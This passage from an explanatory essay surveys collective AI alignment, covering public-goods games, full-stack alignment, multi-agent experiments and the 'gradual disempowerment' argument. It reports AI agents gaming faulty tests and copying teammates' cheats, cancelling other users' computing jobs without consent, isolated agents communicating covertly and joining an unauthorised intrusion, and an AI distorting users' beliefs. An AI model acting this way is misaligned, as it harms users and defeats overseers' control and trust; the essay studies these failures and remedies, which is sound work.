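The commenter who pointed to organisational economics also admitted that the field is unfinished and that simple solutions have been hard to find. The Prague group recognised from the start that sociology, economics, political science and evolutionary biology have partial answers. The disagreement is about whether these answers can be unified. Another critic argued that people understand complex systems such as economies by combining several tools, and that AI safety researchers rely too much on formal mathematics. Kulveit replied that precise definitions matter most when specifying how an AI's values may develop, because its understanding of ordinary words such as "honesty" may change as it becomes more capable.

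Others accept the aim but not the word "hierarchical". Ngo points out that a theory with three layers doing different jobs is hierarchical, yet it does not apply in the same way at every level. He prefers "coalitional" because coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions. The reviewer of Kulveit's post was not convinced by the hierarchical frame either, but agreed that we need to know when a system of agents counts as one agent. The dispute is partly about names, since Kulveit's first requirement already rules out the theory Ngo describes.

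The most damaging objection is that there are still few results. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit said that his group had not yet found the theory it was looking for, and called the project "a bit of a moonshot". He pointed out that inventing game theory took some of the best mathematicians of the last century. Far fewer people have worked on this problem. *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten people are working full-time on a wider area that includes both Kulveit's and Ngo's research.

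By late 2026 there were two substantial formal results. Lee and colleagues had shown when pooled agents can all benefit, and Jørgensen and colleagues had defined when a set of agents behaves like a single agent. Ruffini and Castaldo (2026) proposed a broader theory, which would use the mathematics of data compression to explain what a bacterium, a brain, a corporation and an AI have in common. But nobody had produced a vertical game theory that met all three of Kulveit's requirements.

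The cult example shows that a general theory still needs a measure of how well members can act for themselves that does not depend on preferences the group has given them. The causal test could be a starting point, since it identifies agents by whether they change their strategy when circumstances change. A cult member who keeps recruiting regardless of the harm to their health, finances or friendships responds to fewer changes than before. However, a doctor who stays with patients during an epidemic may be just as hard to deter, so the measure would also have to distinguish commitment from a loss of agency.

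## If every member is aligned, is the collective aligned?

Everyone in a cult may share the cult's goals and still be badly served by it. A collective can also fail when its members each faithfully serve the person they act for but together leave all of those people worse off.

Suppose four AI agents each manage 10 units of money for a different person, the agent's principal. Each agent either keeps the 10 units or pays them into a common fund. The fund multiplies all contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four principals, including those whose agents paid nothing. Economists call this a public-goods game.

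| Agents that contribute | Each contributor's principal gets | Each other principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | – |
| Three | 12 | 22 |
| Two | 8 | 18 |
| One | 4 | 14 |
| None | – | 10 |

An agent gets 6 more for its principal by keeping the money, whatever the others do, because each unit in the fund returns only 0.4 to the principal it came from. Four perfectly faithful agents therefore contribute nothing, and each principal gets 10 instead of the 16 it would get if they all contributed. No agent has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone. All four principals would do better if their agents were less faithful and cared equally about every principal.

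They would also do better if the agents could sign a binding contract to contribute only if everyone does. A faithful agent would sign it, since 16 is more than 10. So whether faithful agents produce a good result depends on what the rules allow them to agree on.

Real language models respond to these incentives. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason before answering become free riders.

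### Good results from selfish members

Conversely, Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent. Each devil needs laws for its own protection but secretly wants to be exempt from them. A good constitution sets these selfish inclinations against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had none.

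A fine can do this in the public-goods game. If an agent loses 0.7 for each unit it keeps, keeping a unit is worth 0.3 and contributing it is worth 0.4. Four selfish agents then contribute everything, each gets 16, and nobody pays a fine. But somebody has to be ready to collect the fines, and a selfish enforcer might take bribes. The rules must also give the enforcer a selfish reason to be honest, as Genoa did by paying its podestà at the end of a successful term.

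The best-known result of this kind is the first welfare theorem, which says that a competitive market in equilibrium always produces a *Pareto optimal* allocation of goods, even if all the traders care only about themselves. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other feasible allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

The proof is short if we leave out production. Suppose some other division of the same goods would make Ada better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ada's new basket must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as they had to spend, assuming people always want more of something. The new baskets together therefore cost more than all the available goods are worth. This is impossible, because they contain only those goods at the same prices.

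The theorem assumes that there is a market for everything people care about, that no trader can influence prices, and that everyone is well informed. *GE Analysis* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, explains how public goods, side effects on other people, market power and unequal information violate these assumptions. The common fund violates the first assumption, because each unit an agent contributes gives the other three principals 1.2 units in total, and there is no market in which they could pay for it.

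Even when the assumptions hold, the result may be very unfair. If Ada starts with all the food and Ben with none, leaving things that way is Pareto optimal, because giving Ben any food would make Ada worse off. A second welfare theorem shows that, under further assumptions, a market can reach any Pareto optimal allocation if wealth is first redistributed in the right way, but it gives no basis for choosing among those allocations. Both theorems also take people's preferences as they are, so someone who buys something because of an addiction counts as well served.

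### Full-stack alignment

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think this way of recording what people want is a large part of the problem. In their main example, a person joins a social media platform hoping for meaningful connection. The recommender system, which chooses what to show, measures this wish as engagement. The company counts daily active users, and the market responds to quarterly revenue. Each level may serve the next faithfully, yet the person may end up scrolling compulsively and no less lonely.

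Edelman and colleagues give two other reasons why institutions drift away from what people value. The first is that some shared goals become hard to express. For example, once political debate about schools centres on test scores, people can't vote for schools that aim to produce creative or well-rounded citizens. The second is that the procedures for correcting institutions, such as elections and regulation, work much more slowly than technology changes. They use the term "full-stack alignment" for aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with people's values at the same time.

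They reject preferences as a record of value because a preference can come from impulse, social pressure or addiction. A choice to put career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from pressure by others. Economists have tried to filter out distorted preferences, but deciding which ones are distorted already requires a view about what is good for people. A preference ranking also leaves out reasons. It can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not the arguments that might lead them to agree.

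Plain text, such as a company's mission statement or the written principles that some developers use to train AI, can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues object that it has too little structure to guide decisions reliably. Suppose an AI has been told to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't settle whether helping means giving the answers, refusing or explaining the concepts. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the system may refuse all medical questions. Text can also contain slogans, which may signal loyalty to a political side more than they describe what someone cares about.

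Edelman and colleagues instead propose *thick models of value*, which specify what form a value must take and how values support one another, but leave people to decide which values to hold. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how we build sentences but not what we say. A model might count only things that people care about for their own sake, which would exclude getting rich as a means to something else. It might require a norm to have a real role in a community's life, or require a new value to correct an error or omission in an old one.

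The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond in situations such as a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when making the choice. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" later emphasised chances for the girl to talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The method combined these judgments into a graph to identify the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

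Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, have few implementations and require disciplines to work together. They also leave open whether the graph method would work in larger and more diverse populations, and how to tell moral assistance from subtle manipulation. In the abortion interviews, for example, a critic could say the interviewer steered religious participants towards gentler answers, while a supporter could say it helped them express what they had cared about all along.

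A more basic difficulty is that better records of value would not help the four agents in the public-goods game, who already know exactly what their principals want. Similarly, a platform that understood connection perfectly would still earn its money from advertising. Edelman and colleagues respond by suggesting intermediaries that would negotiate for thousands of users at once and pay companies according to how much the users' lives improve. This would change the platform's incentives, but much of the improvement would then come from the new contract rather than from better records of value. A platform paid for measured well-being would also have a reason to raise the measurements by the easiest means, and how to prevent that is another of the paper's open questions.

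### Separate agents for separate people

Researchers can now test how well-behaved members perform together by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) does this with 77 scenarios in which users share a limited resource, and either a single coordinator serves them all or each user has a separate agent. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's AI models when the separate agents could message one another.

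| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

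In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Few of these failures look like the free riding in the public-goods game. Many agents did nothing. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group-order task, another agent had nearly always sent the special request before the assistants placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message was not yet in the text they were working from.

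Some agents also helped the group by wronging another user. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without their consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs in which agents did this usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of divided loyalty, because the coordinator also had every user's request in one place. In the clinic, the gap between coordinator and team was much smaller for three of the five models when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, so divided information probably explains a good part of the result.

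### Teams with a common goal

Teams can go wrong even without rival users. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models, also made by Anthropic, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else was treated. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

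Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore poorly predicted how its teams would behave on another.

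Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer finished an assigned part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

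The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a team that misses more cases also spends less. That is reasonable when a missed case means a death, but the gap then reflects a different balance between catching cases and limiting spending, not plain incompetence.

Members can also influence one another to misbehave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report impossible tasks. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' work.

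Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Even on a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

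One could reply that such agents were never properly aligned, because their honesty depended on how the agents around them behaved. Claude Opus 5.5's results support this reply, since it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Better members would evidently prevent some collective failures, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. But the reply does not cover the public-goods game, where the agents' faithfulness causes the failure.

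### Groups of identical agents

Groups can also develop a bias that their members lack. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. The agents chose according to probabilities taken from four language models and remembered their last five encounters. For example, an agent might be equally likely to start with either word but quicker to abandon one of them after a mismatch. Over many encounters, this difference could tip the whole group towards the other word.

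The simulations covered eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes created a preference where individual agents had none, sometimes amplified an existing one, and sometimes reversed it. Individual Llama 3.1 agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and beyond a certain size those that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. It matters little which word a group chooses, but the result suggests that safety tests on small groups can miss how large ones will behave.

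Identical members have trouble when the group needs them to do different things, as in Riedl's guessing game. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that had received the same traffic warning kept avoiding the emptier road. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. It is sensible for one driver to avoid a road that everyone else may take, but journeys take longer when every driver reasons this way.

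### Which remedies worked?

Most of these experiments also tested ways of improving the group's behaviour.

| Problem | What helped | What did little |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sets priorities for the computing budget (Paliskara and colleagues) | A team lead told to rank jobs by value | – |
| The clinic's agents fail to book urgent patients (Paliskara and colleagues) | Instructions to book them the same day and to act on information from other callers | A channel for messages, for most models |
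| Assistants place orders too early (Paliskara and colleagues) | Blocking the order until the agent has read its messages | Letting only a lead place orders |
| Nobody checks the whole program (Srinivasan and colleagues) | A safety lead combined with a written safety specification | Having agents review one another's work |
| Cheating spreads (Vaid) | Warnings before the system accepts a cheat | Warnings after it has accepted one |

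Some of the effects were large. With the new instructions, Opus 5 teams handled 95.3 per cent of the clinic's urgent patients successfully, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. The researchers tested these instructions only on teams, so a coordinator might have improved too. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

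Catching cheats did not prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass the test. Of the agents who then saw them, 34 per cent still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would reduce cheating.

A leader helped where nobody was taking charge and made almost no difference where agents had not read their messages. The successful leaders resemble Hobbes's authorised voice and have a similar drawback, because a group that relies on one agent's judgment depends on that agent being aligned. There also isn't always someone to appoint a leader. Paliskara and colleagues point out that many systems in which different people's agents meet will arise without anyone designing them.

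A group can also benefit from random differences between its members. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide their requests between two services. When each agent received a different number, groups completed more jobs than when all nine received the same number, although the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases.

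### Aligning agents with norms and institutions

In *Alignment is social* (2025), legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield proposes a different target for alignment. She argues that developers are wrong to extract preferences from people, or principles from documents, and build them into AI. People live together by coordinating on shared judgments about what is acceptable, and their institutions keep revising these judgments. A constitution's promise of "due process", for instance, is of little use without courts to decide what the phrase means.

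An AI should therefore have what Hadfield calls *normative competence*, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts. People do this partly by noticing what others punish and whom they treat as an authority. This method works even for "silly rules", which don't directly affect anyone's welfare and can't be deduced from general principles. Hadfield's group is testing whether AI agents learn a community's rules better when they pay special attention to punishment.

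This also challenges thick models of value, which still start by recording what individuals care about. But the two proposals overlap, since Edelman and colleagues also want agents to learn norms from a community's practices.

Vaid's results pose a difficulty for the norm-based approach. The cheating agents were in one sense good at reading their group's norms, because they saw what the system accepted and did the same. Hadfield could answer that a competent agent would have recognised the written instructions as the real authority and the automatic label as a mistake. But the agent would then need a way to decide which authority to follow when the two conflict. A community's norms may also be unjust, and an AI that had only learned to predict what people punish would still enforce them.

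*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) focuses on the rules under which agents work together. It distinguishes collective capability, what a group of agents can achieve, from collective alignment, whether the group keeps to purposes and limits set by people. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which made them more capable. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

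Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions. For example, agents should contribute to the common goods they use, and those in authority should be open to challenge. Reviewers should use different underlying models where possible, because agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence. People should set the goals and acceptable risks, and revise the rules when agents find ways around them.

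Some of these principles need new mechanisms. Reputation helps restrain people who take without giving, but an operator can copy or replace an agent with a bad reputation. MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents, therefore holds the operators accountable. They must review other papers to earn the right to submit their own. Törnberg, who designed and runs the journal, acknowledges that this rule could also encourage careless reviews or deals between operators.

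The principles are untested on AI agents. Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, which is much harder to do with human societies. These experiments could test whether a rule keeps agents pursuing their assigned goals, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

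## Will institutions serve people once they no longer depend on them?

Large organisations need people, so they have a practical reason to treat them tolerably. If the washing-machine firm underpays its engineers, they may leave for a competitor, and if a government loses the loyalty of its police, nobody will enforce its laws. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this reason. People could then lose their influence over economies, states and cultures even if no AI schemed against them.

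A profile by a careers-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, restates the argument as six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems roughly serve human interests.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they rely on human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
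4. AI may win key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which would make the problem worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to stop too.
6. People could lose their influence permanently and, in the extreme case, die out.

The second claim covers two kinds of alignment. One comes from people steering institutions, such as by voting and shopping. The other, *implicit alignment*, comes from an institution's need for people's work and cooperation, and exists whether or not anyone steers it. For example, the firm pays its engineers enough to live on, without any of them having to vote for it, because it could not otherwise make washing machines.

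Each step towards disempowerment could look like a success to the people taking it. A firm that lets AI run its purchasing makes more money, so its competitors copy it. Years later the directors may want to overrule the AI, but the share price falls whenever they try.

### What each system needs from people

In the economy, people earn wages and spend them, and firms make what people will buy. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of US GDP and labour's share of income at about 60 per cent. Consumer spending was still about 68 per cent of GDP in 2024. Labour's share of output in the business sector fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level*, 2026), the lowest in a series that begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). On a third measure, from the Commerce Department,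 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of national income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

These measures count different things, so they do not show a fall from 60 to 49.6 per cent. The record lows also do not show that AI is responsible, because labour's share was already falling in the early 2000s.

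A falling share also doesn't have to make people poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which people consume 70. AI then raises output to 1,000 and people's consumption doubles to 140. Their share of spending has still dropped from 70 to 14 per cent, and most firms now sell to other firms and to governments. The washing-machine firm might earn more making cooling equipment for data centres. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the paper, expects a long comfortable period of this kind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he said the danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete for it with a much larger machine economy.

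States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupying powers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They attribute the difference partly to soldiers and officials being more willing to desert a regime when the protesters are peaceful. A government with automated police and an automated tax base would have much less to fear from desertion. Elections might continue, but Duvenaud thinks competition with other states would leave any winning party few choices.

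Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas. An ideology that ruins its followers usually spreads badly, because they become too poor, too few or too unhappy to promote it. If AI systems write most of what people read and increasingly write for one another, harmful ideas no longer face that limit. Critics accept this part of the argument most readily. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that rejects much of the rest, calls it a great point, but adds that people will still choose what to watch and read. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want, so their choices are a weak check on whoever produces that culture.

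*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further, arguing that the damage starts in culture and spreads to politics and then to economic regulation. It cites the effects of social media algorithms on elections and public trust as proof that this is already happening, but the evidence is weaker than that. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. This greatly changed what people saw but did not significantly change their political polarisation. The experiment could not rule out slower effects, or effects on a society in which everyone uses algorithmic feeds.

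The fifth claim, that losses spread, is broadly plausible, because rich firms lobby governments and governments write the rules for firms. But these links also spread good influences. One critic asked why the three systems, which now serve people fairly well, would not keep each other that way. As in the earlier models of institutions and values, the outcome depends on the starting point and on how quickly each part changes, and nobody has estimated either for AI.

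### States that live from oil

Governments that earn their money from oil depend less on their citizens' work, so they offer a partial test of the second and third claims. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income and religion. It found some support for three explanations. Oil states can tax little and spend a lot, which reduces demands for a say in government. They can also afford stronger security forces. Finally, growth based on oil does not draw people into the education and skilled jobs that help them organise.

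Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that such comparisons confuse cause and effect. A country with a weak economy and an autocratic government may depend on oil because it produces little else. They instead compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely on oil or minerals, and that some became more democratic.

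In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They argued that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, and found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. If they are right, this fits the theory well, because oil matters only once the money reaches the state. They split the data at a date chosen in hindsight, which is a reason for some caution, but the nationalisations are a good independent reason for choosing that date.

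Ross's review *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. This finding is narrower than the claim that a democracy decays once it no longer needs its citizens' work. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But even the richest oil state still needs human police, officials and soldiers, whom advanced AI might replace.

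Several oil states also give their citizens generous benefits and little political power, so people can lose influence without losing their standard of living. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful say in where civilisation goes.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Such a tax could pay for everyone's income, but a state that relied on it would get its revenue from AI rather than from its citizens' work, much as an oil state gets its revenue from oil.

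### Mass armies and the vote

States have also needed people to fight. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studtied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century, and missiles and precision weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) shows that governments taxed the rich most heavily around the two world wars. It explains this as compensation, since a state that conscripted poor people's sons found it hard to refuse demands that the rich pay more. Extending the vote had much less effect on these taxes.

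Voting rights sometimes followed military service. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19, while taking it away from many conscientious objectors for five years. But war cannot be the whole explanation, because New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had no mass army. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Western elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. If they are right, elites would have less reason to share power if AI made revolutions easier to suppress.

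The period after mass armies declined is a better test of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because it shows what states did when they stopped needing so many of their people as soldiers. Top tax rates fell in many rich countries, as the theory predicts. Yet citizens kept the vote, and social spending in rich countries has grown as a share of national income since 1980. The test is incomplete because these states still needed their citizens' work and taxes, but it suggests rights can outlast one of the needs that helped create them.

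### People who do not work

Rich countries also spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Public pensions alone cost the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about 8 per cent of GDP on average. A defender of the argument can explain most of this spending. Pensioners worked earlier and vote in large numbers, children will work later, and today's workers expect to grow old themselves. This explanation applies less well to people with severe lifelong disabilities, whose support seems to depend more on families, law and moral conviction. But in all these cases a working majority supports a minority, and no society has yet had to decide what to do for its members when hardly any of them work.

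Being needed has often failed to protect people. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. In several Gulf states, foreigners do most of the work in private firms but have very few political rights, while citizens, whose work matters less, receive most of the benefits. Implicit alignment therefore requires more than the paper's second claim suggests, because people must also be free to withhold their work by leaving, striking or refusing orders. Duvenaud's remark that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" is too optimistic about the past. The revised premise still supports his worry about the future, because striking gives people little leverage if nobody wants their work.

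### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. In that scenario, people lose influence as AI takes over, which allows AI to take over more. He argues that people would also interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811–12 and farm workers did in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He imagines political conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and people it has displaced. He suggests that the expectation of powerful AI could by itself cause an upheaval large enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

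He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so AI would spread at different speeds and meet different reactions.

The history supports Jedlička's argument better than he suggests when he concedes that the riots often had little lasting direct effect. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found that English constituencies closer to the Swing Riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The following year, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which extended the vote. The rioters seem to have helped change the political system, even though they did not stop threshing machines.

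*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses protest but predicts that AI-enhanced security forces will contain it. Duvenaud adds that unrest might speed up the loss of freedom. He thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and plenty of time to block roads, governments would restrict protest to survive. They would also have less reason to let people move freely, since nobody would need to get to work.

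Resistance such as strikes should work best early, when the danger is hardest to see, because it relies on institutions needing people's work, and AI is expected to remove that need. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking for nearly five months, which worked because studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička's mechanisms make a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but they don't show that people would win. He accepts that suppressing an uprising could entrench the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt.

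### Owners and their AI advisers

Other critics think at least some people would keep control without a revolt. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. Powerful people could also ask truthful AI advisers whether a decision would eventually lead to them losing their position. The post therefore expects a few people to end up with extreme power, and rates this as about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite reliably aligned AI.

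For most people, the difference may not matter much. The poorer half of American households own only about 1 per cent of shares. Kulveit also points out that dividends and taxes reach people only as long as the state enforces property rights and tax law, so people would depend entirely on the state continuing to serve them. Today, by contrast, someone who loses their savings can usually still earn a living. Duvenaud compares future owners to the English aristocracy, who held the land and the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. But he admits that he has no conclusive argument to rule out people keeping a small share of income forever.

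Kulveit doubts that even presidents and chief executives control their institutions as much as these critics assume. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to spend them. One critic replied that the king's loss of power was hardly gradual, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and its allies drove out James II. Kulveit's stronger point is about whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the state as an organisation, officials might end up approving decisions they had no power to change, but if they served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

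Kulveit thinks giving every citizen a loyal AI would help but would not be enough. Firms and governments would have AI too, and could usually afford to run more powerful versions. A person suing a large company can sometimes outwit it today because human brains do the thinking on both sides. The company's AI systems could also share information and plans easily, while millions of personal AIs would represent people who disagree. Kulveit's group wanted to test how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with one another, but lack of money forced it to cut the work to almost nothing.

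The underlying disagreement is about how much keeping people in charge hurts an institution's ability to compete. Suppose two rival firms hand their decisions to equally capable AI systems. The first firm tells its AI to win, and the second tells its AI to win while keeping the directors in control. A defender of the argument predicts that the first firm will win, because waiting for human approval slows the second one down every day. A critic answers that the second firm's AI can compete in the same way and let the directors decide at the end how to use the proceeds. The critic has the better case if AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised for years. If the directors have to keep checking it, the checks will keep slowing the second firm down and leave it at a disadvantage.

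### What early evidence would look like

The claims differ widely in how much support they have.

| Claim | Support so far | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Fairly good, if people can withhold their work | Governments respond less to voters as taxes on wages shrink |
| Steering fails once the need has gone | Mostly conjecture, with mixed evidence from oil states | Voters or shareholders try to reverse automation and repeatedly fail |
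| Losses spread between systems | Plausible but unmeasured | AI firms' growing wealth predicts later changes in law that most voters oppose |
| The loss is permanent and includes everyone | Conjecture | Little that anyone could observe in advance |

The last claim is hard to test because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the absence of any realistic way to regain it. A low labour share is relevant only to the loss of influence. We would learn more from attempts to reverse automation. If a tax office that had automated its decisions could no longer explain or change them when parliament told it to, that would be a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If it could rehire staff and change course within a year, that would be evidence against their concern.

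Some evidence already exists about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI was distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to rate conversations with the potential for such distortion more highly. The study suggests how the problem could grow before AI replaces anyone. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. The study did not measure whether this happens in firms or governments. Researchers could look for it there by comparing the decisions of offices that adopt AI at different times.

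## Can humanity as a whole have goals?

Warnings about disempowerment describe humanity as something that, like a person, could lose control of its future. The philosopher Toby Ord goes further, comparing humanity to an adolescent who is becoming powerful but still immature, and suggests viewing it as a group agent made up of everyone who ever lives. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, takes up this idea but questions whether humanity can yet control what it does.

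In the earlier example, both polluting countries would have been better off if each had emitted about two thirds of a unit less, but they had no way of choosing together. Humanity likewise has no general procedure for making decisions, nobody authorised to speak for it and no reliable way of keeping commitments, though it has partial substitutes.

| What a group agent needs | Nearest substitute | Main limitation |
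|---|---|---|
| A way of making decisions | The UN Security Council, which can bind all member states | It deals only with peace and security, and any of five states can veto its decisions |
| A spokesperson | The UN Secretary-General | States have not agreed to follow what the Secretary-General announces |
| The ability to keep commitments | Treaties and the International Court of Justice | The court can judge only states that accept its jurisdiction, and states can leave treaties, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003 when it renounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

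Commitment is another problem, because Pettit's evidence for group agency comes from a group's dealings with other persons, and humanity has nobody outside it to bargain with. Future generations have a stake in what we promise them, but they can't complain to us if we break the promise.

### Smallpox and the ozone layer

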